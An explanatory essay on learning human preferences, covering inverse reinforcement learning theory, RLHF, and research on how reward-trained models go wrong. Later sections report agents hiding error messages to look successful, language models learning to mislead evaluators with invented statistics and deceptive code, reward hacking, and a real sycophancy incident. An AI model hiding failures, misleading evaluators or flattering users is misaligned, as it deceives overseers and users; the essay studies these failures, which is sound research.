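| Causal entropy maximization | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α |

The model of perfect optimality allows for no error, because it assumes that every action a person takes is a best action and that every other action is worse. If the model is wrong at all, then in some situation she takes an action that is not best or never takes one that is.

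Under the weaker standard, the assumption of noisy rationality works for many more kinds of mistakes. It doesn't matter why a person makes mistakes, or whether the mistakes follow the exponential formula, as long as in every situation she chooses the best action more often than any worse one. If the walker gave in to doughnuts on four days out of ten, an observer who assumed noisy rationality would correctly infer which lunch she prefers, even though her mistakes all go in the same direction. But she gives in on about seven days out of ten, so he infers the wrong lunch.

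Getting the whole ranking right requires much more. Each person's β must stay the same across situations, though it can differ from the assumed value and between people who want different things. If someone is careful in the morning and careless when tired, the model no longer guarantees the whole ranking.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or a wrong assumption about what actions lead to, even under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting quite surprising, because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and may struggle to determine afterwards which γ a person used. But they counted any difference in the best policies as a failure, and they expected a small error in γ to do little harm, which they tested in their next paper.

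### How large the error can be

To measure an error, researchers need a distance between reward functions. Hong and colleagues had used the ordinary distance between the reward values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected that this can be very misleading. Doubling every reward changes the values a lot without changing any preference, while rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 are close together but lead to opposite actions.

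Their own measure first removes the parts of a reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, then scales the remainder to length 1, and takes half the distance between the results. Two rewards that rank all policies the same way are at distance 0, and two that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1. A reward that ranks all policies equally is at distance 0.5 from every reward that does not, so an error of 0.5 is as bad as concluding that a person has no preferences. A small distance also guarantees a small worst-case regret, while a large distance makes a large worst-case regret possible.

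By this measure, a small error in γ can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the neighbor's true values are 100 for the doughnut and 110 for the illness, with γ = 0.9. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 sees her buy 73 percent of the time and infers that buying is worth 1. Under his discount factor, however, her true reward makes buying worth −4.5. In this simple choice, the inferred and true rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1.

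Switching back to the correct discount factor after inferring the reward does not always help. Suppose she also goes to the gym 73 percent of the time. Using γ = 0.95, the observer might explain this with a reward of −94 for the effort and 100 for the benefit one step later, because −94 + 0.95 × 100 = 1. At the correct γ = 0.9, the same rewards give going to the gym a value of −4, although she goes more often than not.

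Skalse and Abate proved that even the smallest error in γ can cause this. If the assumed and true factors differ at all, the three standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. The table shows why. If the observer's γ is too high by Δ, buying appears to be worth Δ × i less to her than it really is, where i is the cost of the illness. If the true value is 1, the apparent value becomes negative once i is greater than 1/Δ. An error of 0.001 is enough if the illness costs 1,110.

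The same holds for mistakes about what actions lead to. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid tries to move in one of four directions but often slips diagonally. Two different reward functions both make the agent prefer going right when it slips, but if it never slipped, one would make it prefer right and the other left. An observer who sees only the slipping agent's policy can't tell which reward function it has, and if he thinks the grid is not slippery, he can infer the opposite of its actual preference.

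They also considered an observer who has the right model but, because his samples are limited, sees the policy slightly wrong. They proved that, for any model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behavior, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead him to infer a reward with almost the opposite ranking. Someone who values a doughnut at 100 and the illness at −111 buys 52 percent of the time when γ is 0.9, because buying is worth 0.1 to her. If she values the illness at −111.2, buying is worth −0.08, and she buys 48 percent of the time. An observer with a few dozen purchases could easily confuse the two.

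This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the errors arise with people who are nearly indifferent, and getting such a person's preference backwards does her very little harm by her own standards. The error looks enormous on this measure only because every reward is scaled to the same length, however little the person cares. The results about γ don't have this weakness, since buying is worth −4.5 in the example and −54.5 in the last row of the table.

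All of these are worst-case results, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. One pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if the model works for almost everyone. An observer who knew something about the true reward might exclude the bad pairs. If he knew that the loss from the illness could not exceed 20, an error in γ of less than 0.05 could never reverse the neighbor's choice. But he would need separate grounds for assuming that rewards are small, and the assumption is doubtful for choices such as smoking or borrowing, where a large benefit now nearly balances a large loss later. Published estimates of how steeply people discount also vary widely, so the error in γ may not be small either.

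The two 2024 papers left hyperbolic discounting, the walker's failing, for later work. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), Skalse and Abate concluded that IRL in general cannot learn enough about such agents to identify even their best policy. In some cases, such as the walker's, it can. If the observer of her two choices thinks that she discounts half as steeply as she does, dividing rewards by 1 + delay/2, the same calculation puts the café ahead by 9 instead of 8. His advice is still correct, because her change of mind between the start and the door rules out most other explanations, and it helps that he knows only three things on the street matter to her.

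### What the observer cannot check

Armstrong and Mindermann left the behavioral model open, whereas Skalse and Abate fix it and measure how much error results if it is wrong. In Skalse and Abate's notation, the 2018 theorem says that for any two rewards R′ and R*, and any model f, there is some model g for which f(R′) = g(R*). If the person's true model g could be anything, no model f would be robust. Each entry in the table of tolerated errors is therefore a condition the person must meet for the inference to be sound.

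Her behavior cannot show whether she does. To tell, the observer would first have to know what she wants, as with Hong and colleagues' bound. The negated twin is the extreme case, since an observer who assumes noisy rationality would infer a reward at distance 1 from the truth.

The results are still useful to someone who has other evidence about people. A psychologist may not know whether the walker prefers the café, but may have good reason to believe that people choose well more often than not when they order in advance and badly when they are hungry at a shop door. The theorems show which of these beliefs the inference depends on. For example, it is worth the effort to estimate the discount factor precisely, but not worth much effort to do the same for β.

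Skalse and Abate concluded that people should use IRL cautiously, examine the rewards it produces before relying on them, and combine it with other kinds of data. They also pointed to planning methods that allow for a mistaken reward, such as avoiding large side effects. The walker's guide might be cautious by acting only on conclusions that hold under every account of her he considers plausible, such as that she wants some lunch. But when she stops at the shop door, he has to wait, lead her on or hand her a doughnut, and each of these will be wrong under some account he has not ruled out.

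## The turn from observed behavior to human feedback

Skalse and Abate advised combining IRL with other kinds of data. By then, many researchers had already turned to people's judgments of a machine's behavior. They let the machine act, showed people the results, and asked which they liked better. Christiano, who had described the easy goal inference problem, was the first author of the paper that made this method practical for large neural networks.

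### Comparing short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without telling them the score. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which one showed better behavior. Three processes ran at the same time:

- The agent practiced, using ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as it could from a reward model.
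- A program took pairs of clips from the agent's behavior and sent them to the person.
- A second program adjusted the reward model, a neural network, to fit all the person's judgments so far.

The reward model gives each step of a clip a reward r̂. To connect these rewards to the person's judgments, the researchers assumed that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / (exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂))

where Σ r̂₁ is the total reward of the steps in clip 1. This is noisy rationality with β = 1 and only two options, and the value of each option is the total reward in its clip. The formula does not need a separate β, because multiplying every reward by the same number has the same effect. Only the gap between the two totals matters, so adding a constant to every step changes nothing if the clips are equally long. This is the harmless ambiguity that Amin and Singh had settled by convention. Christiano and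 colleagues settled it by setting the average reward to zero.

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical method for turning paired comparisons into scores, and from a choice rule named after the psychologists Luce and Shepard, not from IRL. The paper compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose a judge compares a film of the walker's café lunch, worth 9, with a film of her doughnut and the ill afternoon after it, worth 1 in total. Under the formula, the judge would pick the doughnut film about once in 3,000 comparisons. Real people press the wrong button more often than that, even when the right answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that judges answer at random a tenth of the time, which raises the doughnut film's chance to about 5 percent. A single answer can then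 never shift the odds between two reward functions by more than a factor of 19.

The formula also counts every step of a clip equally, as if the judge did not care when things happened. Christiano and colleagues noted that one could instead infer how the judge discounts later steps, but they did not try it.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Each task had a real score, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its progress. They also removed signals such as the end of a game, since the agent could have learned from these what to avoid. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then judged hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds for each pair. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For comparison, the researchers used an artificial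 judge that always chose the clip with the higher real score.

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary training on the true score. With 1,400 comparisons from the artificial judge, agents did slightly better than with the true score, perhaps because the reward model had learned to reward the steps that usually lead to success. Human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as artificial ones, depending on the task. In one task people did better than the artificial judge, apparently because the researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright.

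The Atari games were harder, and the researchers used 5,500 human comparisons for each.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider and Pong | With 3,300 artificial comparisons, agents matched or nearly matched training on the true score |
| Seaquest | With artificial comparisons, the agent got near that level but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | The same with artificial comparisons, but with human ones the agent never got past the first level |
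| Space Invaders and Breakout | Agents improved a lot but never caught up |
| Enduro | Human judges rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent beat one trained on the true score |

The system may have failed on Qbert because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, announcing the work, describes the failures more bluntly, listing Qbert and Breakout as games where the system did not work at all.

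The researchers then trained behaviors that had no score, judging the clips themselves. A one-legged hopping robot learned to do backflips after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300.

People judged about 0.1 percent of what the agents did, according to the published abstract of Christiano and colleagues. For an Atari game, 5,000 judgments cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Reducing the number of judgments further would therefore not have saved much money.

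People had to keep giving judgments throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally forever. People were also more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, and on the robot tasks a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on scores.

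These results show that a reward model can learn a goal from people who know what the goal is. The contractors took their goal from the task description, much like the players in the language experiments of Sumers and colleagues. None of the tests measured what the judges themselves valued.

### Why Leike and colleagues set IRL aside

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made the method the center of a research program. They proposed training a reward model to learn what a user wants and using reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. They assumed that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

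They regarded IRL as one way of training a reward model, with demonstrations as the feedback, and gave two reasons against using it unchanged. The first was that behavior does not determine the reward. For example, any behavior is optimal if the reward is always zero. They noted that Amin and colleagues had used experiments to identify the rewards of a perfectly rational person, and that some weaker assumptions about rationality also work, but they cited Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that the problem cannot be solved in full generality.

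Their second reason was that IRL assumes a person pursues her own reward, even when this is a poor way to tell a machine what she wants. For example, someone who wants coffee at eight every morning could say so in one sentence, but under IRL she would have to make it herself for several days while the machine watched.

Other parts of the paper suggest that Leike and colleagues cared more about the limits of demonstration than about the theorem. A demonstrator has to know which actions lead to success, while someone judging the agent's behavior can leave the agent to find them. Demonstrations also need experts, and much of an expert's thinking does not show in her actions. Leike and colleagues also wanted to leave room for solutions that imitation would miss, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in a famous game of Go, which no human player would have recommended.

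Leike and colleagues defended their first assumption by arguing that most people can learn each other's intentions, so the task cannot be too hard. Armstrong and Mindermann, however, had treated the same ability as a puzzle. Leike and colleagues expected machines to learn such fuzzy concepts from labeled examples, as they had learned to tell cats from dogs, which would mean that the labels have to supply the normative assumptions.

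For tasks too hard for a person to judge alone, they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which the user trains simpler agents to help her judge more capable ones. For example, to judge a fantasy novel written by a machine, she could use agents she had trained in the same way to summarize the plot or check the grammar. The user would do a smaller share of the judging at each stage. They left open whether mistakes would build up from one stage to the next.

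They thought reward modeling's greatest weakness might be that agents find ways to earn reward without doing what the user wants. In one earlier experiment, researchers stopped updating a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Other researchers had already tried to fix the problem with the coffee while still inferring preferences from actions. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. They proved that the person's best strategy may not be to act as an expert would if the robot weren't there. She may do better to accept less reward now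 if the robot learns more about her reward as a result.

Suppose the walker can have lunch on Monday with a friend, which is worth 10 to her, or at the café, which is worth 9. Lunch at the doughnut shop is worth only 1. From Tuesday to Friday her guide will choose for her, and he does not know whether she prefers the café or the doughnut shop. If she joins her friend on Monday, he has to guess, and her week is worth 10 + 4 × 5 = 30 on average. If she goes to the café, he learns where to take her, and her week is worth 9 + 4 × 9 = 45. An observer who assumed she was just choosing the best lunch would wrongly infer she likes the café better than lunch with her friend.

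Christiano and colleagues saw their method as a case of this game in which the person can only state preferences. Leike and colleagues also took from the game the aim of finding efficient ways to communicate what a user wants, but they made two objections to it as a practical plan. First, the robot's success depends on the probabilities it starts with, so the designer has to specify those instead of a reward function. Second, the game assumes that the person can see her own reward function. If she could, she might as well write it down for the robot.

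Playing well is also demanding for the person. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a teacher in a complicated robot task would have to think about both the task and how the robot learns. She might find it easier to do the task nearly as well as she can, as ordinary IRL expects.

In his survey talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah said that such games take an enormous amount of computation and need a good model of how preferences lead to behavior. He thought the theorem ruled out such a model only in the most general case, and called finding one that works for real people "merely very, very difficult." In these games, though, the robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and to let the person switch it off, since her wanting to do so is evidence that it was serving her badly.

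However, uncertainty does not solve the problem the theorem raises. Shah's post *Future directions for ambitious value learning* considers a machine that has learned everything it can and is still unsure between several reward functions. It would average them and maximize the result, which is again a single function that may be wrong. If the machine gave equal odds to the walker's true reward function and its negation, the average would be zero everywhere, and the machine would have no reason to prefer any lunch to another.

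### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Shah's post belongs to *Value Learning*, a series he put together between November 2018 and February 2019. The series includes Christiano's post on easy goal inference, Armstrong's essay on the theorem, and Steinhardt and Evans's essay on wrong models of people. Shah used them to argue against ambitious value learning, the plan to learn a complete account of human values.

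The plan assumes that a machine much more intelligent than people must act as if it were maximizing some utility function. Since maximizing even a slightly wrong function could be catastrophic, people would have to give it the right one, and human behavior looks like a good place to find it. Copying people is not enough, because developers who want better performance would turn to less safe methods. The machine therefore has to separate people's values from their mistakes.

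The theorem matters here because it means that someone has to supply an assumption about how people err. Shah then argued that people are so complicated that any such assumption will be wrong, and that wrong assumptions lead to bad inferences. He also doubted that a single function could describe the best behavior in every possible situation, including those where people have not yet worked out what they would want. These further doubts would remain even if the theorem were false.

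In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah assumed that ambitious value learning could use unlimited computing power and any data, even records of what a person would do in a simulated world with false memories of her life. A reader objected that someone with a different past would be a different person with different values. Shah replied that anyone who believed this had good reason to give up on finding a true human utility function by any method.

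Shah then questioned the plan's starting belief, that an intelligent machine must maximize a utility function. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, as the greedy pair illustrates, so one cannot predict what a machine will do from the fact that it maximizes one. In his example, one could describe a calculator as wanting to give correct answers, but then one would expect it to answer 8 when asked for 5 + 3 even after someone has hit it with a hammer. He still thought that people would probably build machines that pursue goals, and that these could be dangerous. But since people would be choosing to build them, they could also choose other designs.

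One alternative is narrow value learning, which Shah described as producing the behavior people want in a limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. Copying a person is the simplest form. Learning from comparisons can go further, since people can often recognize good behavior that they could not produce themselves. Christiano defined narrow value learning as learning a person's instrumental goals, the things she wants as a means to something else. In the walker's case, this might be getting to the café before it fills up, while ambitious value learning would require learning why lunch there matters to her, and how much compared with everything else in her life. Shah thought the two definitions referred to the same idea.

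Shah also observed that nearly all research on learning preferences, including most IRL, was already narrow. If so, the theorem counts against a project that few IRL engineers had taken on. But he thought narrow methods still faced the underlying difficulty. A machine that learns from people's feedback has to make some assumption about how to interpret it, and Shah recommended identifying that assumption in every proposal.

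### Whether the theorem caused the change

DeepMind announced the method of learning from human feedback on June 12, 2017, and OpenAI announced it the next day. Armstrong and Mindermann posted their proof that December, so its publication could not have prompted the method.

The argument behind the theorem might still have influenced the work informally. Christiano had reached a similar conclusion on his own, and he and his colleagues thanked Owain Evans, who had modeled the walker's kind of temptation, for reading a draft of the 2017 paper. But the paper gives other reasons. It presents IRL as a reasonable choice when demonstrations exist, but says that people cannot easily demonstrate some tasks, such as moving a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman body. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that worked for such tasks, was usable by non-experts, could handle large problems, and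 needed little human time. The introduction does not mention irrational people. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the motive as removing the need to write goal functions by hand, since a slightly wrong function can lead to dangerous behavior.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained and defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people to evaluate what it does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, partly because consequences are hard to evaluate. His argument for starting with feedback is that it is simple, and this argument does not depend on IRL being impossible.

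Leike and colleagues cited the theorem, but three of the six had worked on the 2017 paper and were continuing a project begun before the proof appeared. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes learning from comparisons as a search for the same hidden reward function as in IRL, using a person's preferences instead of her policy. It treats the two as related techniques and notes that learning from comparisons can need little feedback.

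RLHF became widely known through language models, especially OpenAI's ChatGPT, though people disagree about how much it contributed to them. In the comments on Christiano's post, one participant called it approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT's success had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. The opposing view was that imitation worked nearly as well. Another comment argued that the team behind ChatGPT would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good anyway. Both sides explained RLHF's spread by how well it worked and who was working on it. Engineers had practical reasons for using it that did not depend on the theorem. The theorem had more influence on researchers concerned with AI safety, where Shah used it to argue against a particular goal.

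### Where the two methods are used now

Inverse reinforcement learning has continued mainly in the narrow domains where Christiano thought a simple model of human error was nearly right. Many researchers use it as a way to imitate people that needs fewer examples and handles new situations a little better. A reader of Shah's series described another advantage. Suppose a person does A half the time and B half the time, and the machine can reproduce only A. A machine that copies her will attempt B half the time and fail, while one that infers a reward can learn that A is good enough and stick to it.

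Recent work on driving and robotics fits this pattern. In 2025 Banerjee and colleagues inferred the attention habits of simulated drivers, and *Supervised Reward Inference* trained robot arms on rewards inferred from flawed demonstrations. *QuickLAP*, from the same year, combines a person's physical corrections with what she says. It comes close to an assistance game, since she pushes and speaks to inform the robot. Theoretical research has also continued, with Skalse and Abate's 2025 results on people who do not discount exponentially and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* in 2026.

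Comparisons remain in use as well, sometimes without a reward model. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the agent's own policy as the score. If τ⁺ is the course of action a person preferred and τ⁻ is the one she rejected, the method assumes that

P(τ⁺ preferred) = π(τ⁺)^α / (π(τ⁺)^α + π(τ⁻)^α)

where π(τ) is the probability that the policy takes the whole course τ, and α sets how strongly differences in probability count. If the guide's policy takes the walker to the café with probability 0.6 and to the doughnut shop with probability 0.2, the formula predicts that she prefers the café with probability 0.75 when α is 1, and 0.9 when α is 2. Training then raises the probability of whatever she actually chose. Since π(τ)^α equals exp(α log π(τ)), this is still noisy rationality over two options, with α in the place of β and the logarithm of the policy's probability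 in the place of the reward.

Reward models are still common enough that Christian and colleagues could compare ten leading open-weight ones in 2026. Their continued use does not show how much of a current chatbot's training depends on human judgments. Anthropic began replacing some human judgments with a language model's in 2022, when it introduced its written constitution.

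## Whether human feedback escapes the theorem

Labelers compare a machine's outputs so that a company can train a reward model. Their answers are behavior, so the 2018 theorem applies to them. Suppose the walker compares films of lunches so that a guide can learn where to take her. The answers she would give to every possible pair of films form a policy. What she wants is the reward function, and the judgment that turns it into answers is the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Any reward function therefore fits any set of labels, given the right planner.

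The degenerate pairs also apply to human feedback. She may have no preferences about lunch and answer by a fixed rule, or all her answers may be right by definition. She may also always pick the film she likes less, in which case a guide who trusts her labels will take her to the wrong shop every day. More comparisons can't rule out any of these possibilities, because each one fits every answer she gives.

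RLHF rules out competing explanations of labelers' choices through its comparison formula, which assumes that labelers are right apart from noise. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) restates an earlier proof that, if this assumption is true, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every output up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. But the assumption is still normative, because we cannot tell from the labels alone whether they are right.

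Learning from human feedback often rests on a better assumption than IRL does, because people can recognize a good choice that they fail to make. The walker gives in to the doughnut at the shop door, but if she compares a film of her café lunch with a film of her doughnut and the ill afternoon after it, she will almost always pick the café, which scores 9 to the doughnut's 1. If the films show only the first bite, the doughnut scores 10 to the café's 9, and she will pick it 73 percent of the time. Her answers therefore depend on which films someone decides to show her.

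### Labelers who differ from one another

A reward model usually learns from many people at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what it learns when the labels depend on what they call hidden context. This is information missing from the training data, such as the labeler's income, mood or instructions.

Suppose 60 percent of labelers prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of value, and the other 40 percent prefer B to A by 10 units. Every labeler correctly picks the answer she values more.

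| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To 60 percent of labelers | 1 | 0 |
| To 40 percent of labelers | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4 |

A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. The reward model therefore looks for rewards r that satisfy

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 0.6

which gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The learned reward favors A, although B is worth far more on average. It would be the same if the minority valued B at 1,000, because a comparison records which answer a labeler prefers and not by how much.

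Some noise would help in this case. If both groups followed the comparison formula with β = 1, the majority would pick A only 73 percent of the time and the minority would almost never pick it. A would then win 44 percent of comparisons, and the learned reward would favor B by about 0.25. Chan and colleagues had found the same effect in IRL, where occasional mistakes reveal how much a person cares.

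In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves its answers for most students and seriously harms the few who need the money.

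Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs ranks options by what voting theorists call the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that labelers prefer it to another option, so with more than two options, its rank depends on what else is on the list. Suppose 60 percent of a guide's customers rank the café first, a fresh doughnut second and a stale one last, while 40 percent rank the fresh doughnut first, the stale one second and the café last. If the guide compares only the café and the fresh doughnut, the café wins with 60 percent. If he adds the stale doughnut, the café still wins 60 percent of its comparisons, but the fresh doughnut wins 40 percent against the café and all of them against the stale one. Its average is 70 percent, so the model ranks it above the café.

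The café lovers could prevent this by claiming to like stale doughnuts better than fresh ones. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards such misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits the problem. When labelers misreport, their answers are no longer their true preferences plus noise, even if each of them knows exactly what she wants.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons of this kind, however many there are. Hidden context is harmless under some conditions, such as when it adds the same kind of random error to every option. Occasional distraction does little damage, but a family income that affects only the labeler's view of the Pell Grant may do a lot.

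Average value is not obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A company has to choose how to weigh its labelers' preferences against each other, and if it fits the comparison formula, it has chosen the Borda count, perhaps without knowing it.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested it on a dataset where labelers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Using prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4 percent of the prompts, one trained on the harmlessness labels for 3.7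 percent, and one trained on both for 25.1 percent. When they used only the low end of the new model's range, the figure fell to 13.4 percent, and the model was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. This works if caution is the right response to disagreement. That is plausible for dangerous requests, but caution would not have helped the students who needed the grant.

### Labelers who see only part of what happened

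Lang and colleagues kept a single labeler with fixed preferences but limited what she could see. In their main example, an agent installs software and the labeler reads the log. The agent can suppress a command's error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the labeler can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

The labeler follows the comparison formula, but she judges each record by the value she expects, given what she believes happened. Suppose a visible failure is worth −10, a hidden failure −11 because the user has to track it down later, and not trying 0. If the labeler thinks a blank log means a hidden failure 10 percent of the time, she values a blank log at −1.1. She will prefer it to an honest error message worth −10, although a hidden failure is worse than a visible one. She would have to suspect a hidden failure more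 than about 91 percent of the time to prefer the error message. In simulations of the paper's own version of the example, the agent switched between hiding errors and reporting them exactly where the theory predicted.

In this setting, RLHF trains an agent to produce results that look good to the labeler. Lang and colleagues assumed that the same events always leave the same record, and compared a policy that looks best but isn't with one that is best but doesn't look it. They proved that the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the labeler overestimates the agent's results more than she would under the truly best policy, and the agent scores higher for it. In overjustification, the agent gives up real value to keep the labeler from underestimating its results. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies if he spends the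 whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

A correct model of the labeler's beliefs would not always solve the problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the labeler thinks both equally likely, her feedback determines only their average value. An average of 10 could mean that each is worth 10, or that success with suppressed errors is worth 20 and success without suppression is worth 0. An agent trained on the second set of values would always suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom in the values the ambiguity, and no amount of feedback reduces it.

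They tried the correct model in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It led to the best policy in three, but they attributed one of these successes to luck because their theory predicted ambiguity there too. They also proved that if no ambiguity remains, a small error in the model of the labeler's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's for the discount factor, but it requires knowing roughly what labelers believe about things they cannot see.

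### Models that learn to persuade

Lang and colleagues simulated their labelers, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real people on tasks with known answers. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbot answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

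They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
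|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. They learned to invent authoritative-sounding statistics and to argue consistently for one answer, where earlier they had sometimes defended one and then the other. Their programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote despite being wrong. The students spent slightly more time on the programs and wrote more tests, but judged them less accurately. With two possible answers, an error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than chance.

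The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled the evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the problem.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage, and that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent no longer contained the answer. Under these conditions, a model can only learn to sound correct. They fixed these faults in the setting with the general reward model, and also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. The model's accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during RLHF. They did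 not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real labelers don't have time to check long documents. The experiment therefore tests what happens when the source of feedback has too little information, as in Lang and colleagues' theory, and is weak evidence about companies that give their reward models enough information. The program task is less affected by the critique. The critics found that the training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect on that task. The critics accepted that training on human approval creates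 an incentive to mislead, and noted that this had already happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

### Flattery

OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

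The GPT-4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check," according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. This is the company's own account, and it does not show how much the buttons alone contributed, because the update combined several changes.

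A thumbs-up is like the walker's opinion of her first bite. She sincerely prefers the doughnut at that moment, and no one asks her again in the afternoon. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model was slightly "off," but the company released it because users in trials liked it. Those trials relied on the same kind of judgment as a thumbs-up, so they were unlikely to expose its faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all, which is the problem of hidden context on a very large scale.

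Two papers from 2026 explain how a modest bias in labels can turn into strong flattery, and why ordinary quality checks may miss it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses the same comparison formula. Training makes agreement more common if agreement has a positive covariance with learned reward. This means that, among the answers the model would give without that training, those that agree with the user have higher rewards on average.

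For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim half the time, and labelers prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons. The learned reward is 0.41 higher for the agreeing answer, as with A and B. In a standard form of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of each answer by exp(k × reward), where k sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. At k = 1, the model agrees 60 percent of the time, matching the labelers' preference rate. At k = 5 it agrees 88 percent of the time, and at k = 10, 98 percent.

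*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction that stops training from increasing agreement with the user and otherwise changes the result as little as possible. But someone has to specify what counts as agreement, and training should increase agreement when the user is right. The correction therefore adds another normative assumption about which of the labelers' preferences to ignore, though this assumption is fairly safe when the user's claim is plainly false.

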